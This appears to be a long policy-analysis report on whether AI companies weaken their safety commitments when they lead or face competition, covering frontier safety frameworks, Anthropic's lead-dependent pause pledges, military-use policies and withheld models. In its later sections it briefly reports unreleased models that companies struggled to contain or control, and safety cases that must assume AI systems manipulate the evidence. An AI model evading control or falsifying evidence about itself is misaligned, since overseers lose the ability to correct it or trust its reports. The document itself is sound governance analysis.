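Companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings on the strict reading, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (p = .02). Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because summary writers who had simply lost track of the edits should have missed both kinds about equally often. But the writers may instead be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

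On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening. This looks more like favourable presentation than concealment. DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities in the revision that dropped the doubling example.

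Much of the difference also comes from one company, DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, Zhu's counts show that companies clearly announced 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings. The overall gap also appears in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, which is some evidence of a general pattern, but four of those revisions contained four strengthenings or fewer.

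### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the remaining 466 after spot-checking 45 and finding one error. Claude repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier results, and Zhu reviewed the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. Fresh copies of Claude coded those rows again, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

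No second human coded anything independently. All these checks also relied on Zhu's codebook, so they show that similar models apply its rules in similar ways but don't test whether the rules are right. Using an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic and its competitors could also bias the results, especially since Anthropic's revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as Anthropic's frameworks had one of the highest rates of weakening.

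The findings on whether commitments became stronger or weaker are more reliable than those on whether companies announced the changes. The two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on the first question. On the second, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Reviewing the disputed rows lowered the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent, so the claim that companies clearly announce only about a third of their changes is fairly solid. The share they leave out altogether is less certain, because the same review cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent.

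### Whether the leaders weakened more

Zhu did not compare companies that were ahead with companies that were behind. The totals below were calculated separately by adding up Zhu's counts for each pair of versions. "Weakened" again includes removals and relocations, and a commitment that appeared in several versions counts each time.

| Company | Earlier commitments | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakened, as a share of changes |
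|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 142 | 103 | 14 | 88% |
| OpenAI | 41 | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 23 | 17 | 58% |
| xAI | 175 | 43 | 23 | 65% |
| Meta | 49 | 11 | 13 | 46% |
| Microsoft | 40 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Naver | 17 | 11 | 4 | 73% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually regarded as the three leaders, weakened 156 of the 189 commitments they changed, or 83 percent. The other four weakened 74 of 118, or 63 percent. (These add up to 307 changes, while Zhu's text gives 306, because two of the study's tables differ by one for a DeepMind revision. The percentages aren't affected.)

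This gap, which seems to support the view that advantage loosens commitments, depends heavily on which companies count as leaders. If xAI and Meta, which also build frontier models, are counted as leaders, the leaders weakened 75 percent of the commitments they changed and the other two companies weakened 71 percent, so the gap nearly disappears.

The 189 changes come from five revisions by three companies, and Anthropic alone made 117 of them, so they are not 189 independent pieces of evidence either. DeepMind's share was lower than the average for the companies behind it. Anthropic's figures come from two very large rewrites, because Zhu left the company's smaller, redlined revisions out of the main results. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic left 56 of 61 commitments unchanged and weakened four.

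The leaders may also have had more to weaken. By number of commitments, this is clearly true only of Anthropic, but the kind of commitment also matters. In March 2025, METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had all nine elements it looked for in a framework, including conditions for halting both development and release. Microsoft also had all nine, while xAI and Naver had five each. xAI hadn't promised to halt either development or release, so it had no such promise to weaken.

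Most of the companies that were behind also weakened their commitments more than they strengthened them. If being ahead were the main cause, these companies should have kept or tightened their commitments. The pattern fits competition better, since every company in a close race has a reason to loosen burdensome rules. It also fits a third explanation, that the early frameworks may have been badly designed and the companies learned which rules didn't work. Zhu's counts can't separate these explanations, because they don't measure how far ahead each company was when it revised its framework.

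### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concentrates on probably the most important kind of commitment, a company's pledge to pause on its own if its systems approach certain danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

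These four companies also received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. The other five got a D or worse, and four of them had not published one. Ranking companies by who broke the fewest promises would therefore put some of the least careful near the top.

Meta's case is more complicated than the general finding suggests. Its April 2026 framework changed the rule for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", and Meta stated this plainly in its list of revisions. The new text still bars release unless Meta has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the old text also called for Meta to work towards that level. In the same revision Meta added 57 commitments, according to Zhu, and its overall index rank rose from sixth to fourth.

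Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Meta's text, at least. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers modify their models. These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinions, but anyone can confirm in the companies' own documents that the pledges were weakened.

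### Promises to the White House

Frameworks alone can't show whether companies kept their promises, but studies of what the companies did can help. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

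The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, then the members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's top score is evidence against the idea that being ahead makes companies careless about their promises.

But this is weak evidence that being ahead makes companies better at keeping their promises. The top companies are large, and all six were in the first group to sign. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had five months to show results. Some promises also suited companies that build frontier models better than companies that mostly use other people's. Wang and colleagues looked at a single date, so they couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour to keep a promise or would have done the same anyway.

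The scores also measure disclosure more directly than conduct. The average score for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model) was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't want to describe to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight areas.

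OpenAI weakened its written commitment to external testing but apparently continued the practice. The first version of its framework promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to its own discretion, and Zhu found no mention of the change among the twelve items on the company's list. Yet a year later the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of external testers. If testing became expensive or embarrassing, OpenAI could now stop without breaking its written commitment.

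Companies have continued to make new promises while loosening old ones. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments published by President Trump, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Their earlier promises to the Biden administration still stood, although the government had rescinded its own executive order on AI. This fits the view that companies adjust their stated values to their audience, since they made new promises to a new administration.

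### Limits on military use

OpenAI, Meta and Google all restricted military uses of their AI, then loosened those restrictions within the same thirteen-month period. Comparing them is useful because their positions at the time were quite different.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of change | January 2024 | November 2024 | February 2025 |
| Position | Ahead, with the strongest public model | Somewhat behind, and letting others download its models | Near the front, with close rivals |
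| Earlier rule | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | No military use of its Llama models | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| Change | Dropped the general military ban but kept a ban on weapons | Kept the ban but exempted American defence and security agencies and their contractors | Dropped both limits |
| Stated reason | Clearer rules, and some national security work fits its mission | American security and technological leadership | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

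The Future of Life Institute says that these companies and Anthropic previously banned military applications, but Google's ban was only partial. When Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, it ruled out weapons but said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

When OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy, it described the new version as clearer and more specific and did not mention the removal. After journalists noticed, it said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That work had begun before the policy changed. Meta instead kept its general ban on military use and announced an exception for the military customers it most wanted.

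OpenAI kept its ban on weapons when it led the field, while Google dropped its ban when it had several close competitors, so the company furthest ahead did not loosen its rule the most. With only three companies, this could easily be chance, and their original rules also differed. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that being ahead caused the changes, since companies in all three positions loosened their rules.

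Rivalry explains more of the change, but not quite in the way the second view predicts. Google and Meta both justified their changes by citing competition between countries, not the need to keep up with another company. Defence agencies were also becoming important customers, and they would want to hear appeals to national security. A change of government can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Meta made their changes before Trump won the 2024 election. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract over them.

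xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work too, but apparently had no ban to abandon.

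## AI safety pledges that depend on who is ahead

Few organizations write down in advance what they will owe the public if they get ahead. Anthropic has done so, and OpenAI once promised what it would do if a rival got ahead. Both companies have also reserved the right to relax their rules if a competitor behaves recklessly. These pledges are conditional, like the NSA's "nobody but us" rule, and they show how the companies think a lead should change their duties.

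### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included the pledge to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR that year to develop the idea of such policies. One goal was to give companies a strong reason to build protections quickly, by having them declare that it isn't safe to train certain kinds of models without those protections.

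Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow escape clause. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments first. In October 2024 it widened the clause. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The wider clause is more likely to apply, because a careless competitor is quite likely in a close race and a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe might never appear.

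This change left the main pledge in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The two differ greatly in what they cover once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's plan for that point is mostly a list of tasks: carry out ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its own development work and test its models' behaviour. Its recommendation is that developers achieve a particular result, a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state,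 could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's reasons

An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's full explanation relies less on competition. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

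Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited the research organization RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected that competition would later make it too hard to keep.

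Anthropic loosened its rules when they were about to matter more, which invites suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that its latest model had not (Anthropic, 2026). It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It had also considered keeping the pledge and instead defining the stricter safeguards so that they would be easy to meet. That would have been reinterpretation, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

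Anthropic also tightened some rules. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review an unredacted or nearly unredacted copy. This makes it more believable that the company had learned from experience, although the new rules require disclosure rather than the restraint required by the rule it dropped.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, cautiously accepts the change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

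### People who had relied on the pledge

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but was much less forgiving. He thought breaking a commitment officially showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. He still concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

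Some people had treated the pledge as the main reason to trust Anthropic. One critic recalled asking employees about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many denied that the company had broken any such promise and said critics should hold it to the scaling policy, which they presented as its explicit commitment. The critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

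The policy had contained an escape clause from the beginning, in a footnote that anyone could have read. But that is a weak defence if employees described the policy as binding. The pledge had helped Anthropic answer its critics for more than two years, and those critics had no say when the company withdrew it.

### What Anthropic promises if it is in the lead

Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. As of mid-November 2026, the latest version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. The appendix gives Anthropic the following duties once it has a "highly capable" model. The last row applies when neither of the others does.

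| Competitive position | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
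| A competitor is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic also makes a commitment that applies regardless of who is ahead. If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

A leading company's duty to pause follows naturally from Anthropic's argument about competition. If no rival is close, a pause doesn't let a careless company set the pace, so that excuse for not pausing no longer applies. But each condition in that first row needs a closer look.

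A model counts as **highly capable** if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. That can happen if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It can also happen if the pace of AI progress doubles from its earlier level, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of progress brought a ninefold increase, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold increase, as much as two normal years would produce.

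Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The April revision made clear that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling progress is much harder. Progress comes from both computing power and better software, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software may have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If doubling productivity had been enough, the company would probably have crossed the threshold well before November. Anthropic called the April change a clarification,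 which is plausible because the original wording was about AI progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model did not seem to meet it. In the stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It didn't identify those models or say when they would arrive, so it isn't certain that Anthropic "will imminently develop" one, as the appendix requires. But Anthropic didn't wait until it had observed the doubling, as a company looking for a way out could have done.

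Now that the threshold has been met, the requirement for **clear evidence about competitors** is probably the condition that matters most. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "clear", and it admits it often won't know enough about other companies to tell which situation it is in. Suppose its staff think the nearest rival is probably five months behind, but see a one-in-five chance that the rival has an unreleased model almost as good as theirs. Anthropic would probably be well ahead, but it could honestly say it lacked clear evidence, and would then have no duty to delay.

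The recommendations for making a strong argument for safety are demanding. They call for evidence that even a malicious insider with full access could not do much more harm with the models, and the argument must account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But the recommendations don't set a test that a model must pass, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

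Anthropic's duty to delay begins with clear evidence of a lead but ends when the company no longer *believes* the lead is significant. Delaying also shrinks the lead. If Anthropic were five months ahead and considered two months insignificant, it would have to wait at most about three months, assuming its rivals kept their pace. It could then continue without ever having made the strong argument. In the critical forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have less than a month of lead available for such a delay. If that is right, the promise may never require a delay.

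### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead

An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy. The chief executive and this officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about it. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a formal role in governing the company. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

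Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic would probably need that argument to proceed with a highly capable model without a strong case that the model is safe. Nobody has to give similar approval to a finding that the company is *not* clearly ahead. However, Anthropic has promised to show the full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

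In another post, Mowshowitz complained that the policy sets no conditions that a model must meet before release. He also wanted a firm commitment to maintain the practical ability to pause. Without one, a company could sincerely decide to delay and find that it had not prepared to do so.

Outsiders have had some access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The disagreement was narrow, since METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

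Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A careful company should perhaps hide such information, but a closer race gives Anthropic more reason to withhold the evidence about its progress that outsiders would need to judge whether it is ahead.

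Even an evaluator with complete access to Anthropic couldn't determine whether it was ahead without also seeing inside its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports placing outside evaluators with employee-like access in AI companies generally. The same evaluators working in several companies could judge the lead better than any company can.

### OpenAI's promises about rivals

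OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, dealt with the opposite case, in which OpenAI fell behind. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

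This promise is more generous than anything in Anthropic's appendix, because OpenAI would drop out of the race rather than just lose a few months. It is also easier to avoid, because OpenAI would first have to admit that a rival was closer to success and deserved its trust. When several companies are within months of each other, a two-year trigger can apply to all of them at once, and each can say it expects to finish first. The Charter also didn't explain what OpenAI should do if it stopped competing with a careful company while a careless one stayed in the race.

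In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, which isn't difficult if that developer has hardly any safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not include this last condition.

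The two promises apply to different situations, so they don't contradict each other, but both give OpenAI an incentive to think badly of its rivals. OpenAI has to help a leading rival if that rival is trustworthy, but if the rival is reckless, OpenAI can keep competing and may be able to relax its own rules.

### Why a leader would doubt its lead

The NSA's rule gave the agency a reason to overestimate its lead. Anthropic's promise restricts the company only if it is ahead, which gives it a reason to underestimate its lead. This can happen without anyone lying, because evidence about competitors' secret models is always incomplete, and people who want to continue will find rumours that competitors are close more convincing than rumours that they are behind.

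The company's strategy adds to this incentive. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more power to move other companies towards better practices when it is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports a harsher version from Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, who claims the company thinks it must stay ahead because only it will take the right precautions. If Anthropic's leaders do believe this, a delay that uses up their lead will seem dangerous to them, even though their policy calls for it.

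Anthropic also faces some pressure to say it is ahead. Customers, investors and potential employees like to hear that a company is winning, and Anthropic can't easily tell them so while telling safety researchers that it isn't sure. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But a commercial lead isn't the same as a research lead, so Anthropic could consistently claim one and doubt the other.

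If advantage loosens commitments, we should expect Anthropic to decide that the conditions for delay are never quite met, or to redefine them as its lead grows. If competition is the problem, we should expect the promise to delay to hold while the lead is comfortable, and companies to use their escape clauses when a careless rival catches up. Anthropic's policy is roughly based on the second theory. The hospital evidence is a reason for caution about that theory, because hospitals with extra money could afford to be more generous and mostly weren't.

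If organizations change their stated values to suit their audience, the promise may have been meant to reassure people who were upset about losing the old one. One small piece of evidence is consistent with this explanation. In April 2026, after readers questioned the new text, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had always been true.

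In November, Anthropic decided to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The decision doesn't settle which view is right. Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary steps towards legislation he would like to see, so they don't show that Anthropic considers itself bound by its promise about being in the lead. Anthropic also plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy would be more useful to outsiders if it specified how many months count as a significant lead and who other than Anthropic would measure it.

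## What AI companies did with capabilities that others lacked

Anthropic's promise about being in the lead is too recent to have much of a record. But on several occasions AI companies have had a capability that outsiders lacked, and we can check whether they did what they had said they would do.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news articles, spam and impersonations.

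When it was founded in 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Its April 2018 Charter predicted that OpenAI would publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI had therefore loosened its wording ten months before it announced GPT-2.

OpenAI's lead was short, and the company acknowledged at the time that other researchers could reproduce the model. It released larger versions in May and August. That same August, two Brown University researchers released a copy of the full-sized model, which they had built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

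So OpenAI became open again after it lost its advantage. But it had said in February that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, so it might have released the model anyway. Critics had also complained that the secrecy exaggerated the danger and made the research harder to check.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. When it built GPT-3 the next year, it sold access to the model and never released the weights. It gave two reasons, controlling misuse and earning income, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each one mattered.

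### Who received Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could repair important software first.

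The group given access included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others. Anthropic helped pay for their access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its detailed report on a model, without selling the model.

It is hard to say how exclusive the capability was. Mythos solved 97.6 percent of the problems in a leading American mathematics competition, compared with 42.3 percent for Anthropic's previous best model. That is a large jump, but it doesn't show how Mythos compared with the models OpenAI and Google had internally.

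Anthropic held Mythos back although it had no clear written duty to do so. It had dropped its general pledge to pause six weeks earlier, and it had not yet concluded that any model was capable enough to trigger its promise about being in the lead. OpenAI also did more than its policy required when it kept using outside testers after making them optional.

Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was necessary. The forum post on AI-enabled coups raised the main objection, which was that a few private actors were deciding who got to prepare. The best-known members were nearly all large American companies, and some were Anthropic's customers or investors. A small software maker in another country had to hope that one of them would find the flaws in its products. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its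 Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, but it still chose the members.

Anthropic had said from the start that it didn't plan to release this model but eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" (quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed). It largely followed that plan, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations on 1 September. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that these are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to a weaker model.

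The public therefore waited almost five months for a model of this kind. The wait may have ended because safeguards had improved, or because rivals had made progress, since withholding a capability protects fewer people once others sell it. Either way, Anthropic gave up some sales in the meantime, which is more than we would expect from a company using its lead only to make money.

### The Pentagon's only frontier model on classified networks

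Anthropic also had an unusual position inside the American military. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it became the first major AI company to agree to work on classified military networks in late 2024. By February 2026, Claude was one of two large generative models on those networks and the only frontier model, as Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported. (Some accounts call it the only model there, which slightly overstates the case.)

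A defence official told Defense One that a key reason for this was convenience, because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest part of the Pentagon's computing. Better technology was not the main reason, since OpenAI, Google and xAI had roughly comparable models and also held $200 million contracts with the Pentagon.

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei said its contracts had never included either use. The Pentagon denied wanting to do either but demanded access for "all lawful purposes". Officials considered it unworkable to argue with a supplier about individual cases, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The military's use of Claude in a raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro had worsened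 relations.

The Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off and declare it a supply chain risk unless it agreed by the evening of 27 February. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the technology without permission. Amodei replied that by making both threats, officials were treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

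He refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was applying the label (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

In August, a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and permanently blocked the measures it was reviewing, according to Techdirt. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second legal rule, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the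 full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has so far kept its limits despite losing the defence work.

Anthropic's position on the classified networks gave it some bargaining power. People familiar with the dispute thought the military would need at least three months, and possibly more than a year, to replace Claude there. But depending on one supplier also made the Pentagon less tolerant of its limits. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission. The appeals court accepted a similar fear, that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorized.

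Anthropic kept the two limits after it lost exclusive access, so that access can't be what sustained them. Competition didn't make it drop them either, although OpenAI was ready to take its place. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause while negotiating safeguards that reportedly restrict the same two uses. OpenAI may have got nearly the same limits with less conflict, but the contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the clause or the safeguards would prevail if they contradicted each other.

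Three days before the deadline, Anthropic had published the policy that dropped its pledge to pause. It is odd that a company would abandon one commitment and accept a government ban to keep another in the same week. The most likely explanation is that a pause would have let rivals get ahead in research, whereas refusing two military uses lost Anthropic customers but didn't slow its work on the next model. The military limits were also easy to understand, so people would have noticed if the company had given in.

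### Stronger models that the public could not use

By autumn 2026, the most important capabilities that outsiders lacked were in models the companies had not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. They said the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

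The claim about capability comes from anonymous sources, who can exaggerate, but public evidence supports it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Neither company had strictly exclusive access, since the other had comparable models, but both had capabilities that customers, universities and most governments lacked.

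Employees at AI companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also widen the gap between the companies and everyone else, because a company could use its best model to build the next one without releasing either. Someone looking only at its releases would see restraint, even though withholding the models could also give the company a research advantage.

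In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it used models itself. This standard is stricter than one that covers only public releases, and it matters most when a company keeps its strongest models internal. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit anyway.

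### Anthropic slows down

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing some of its work. CyberScoop conflated two of the measures, which restrict different things.

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data | At least six weeks, from November to January |
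| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable | 14 days, as an experiment |

Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

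No outsider forced Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model, and at first sight the delay supports the idea that a strong position permits restraint. The company had raised $81 billion days earlier in the largest stock-market debut on record, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it could easily afford to wait. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement.

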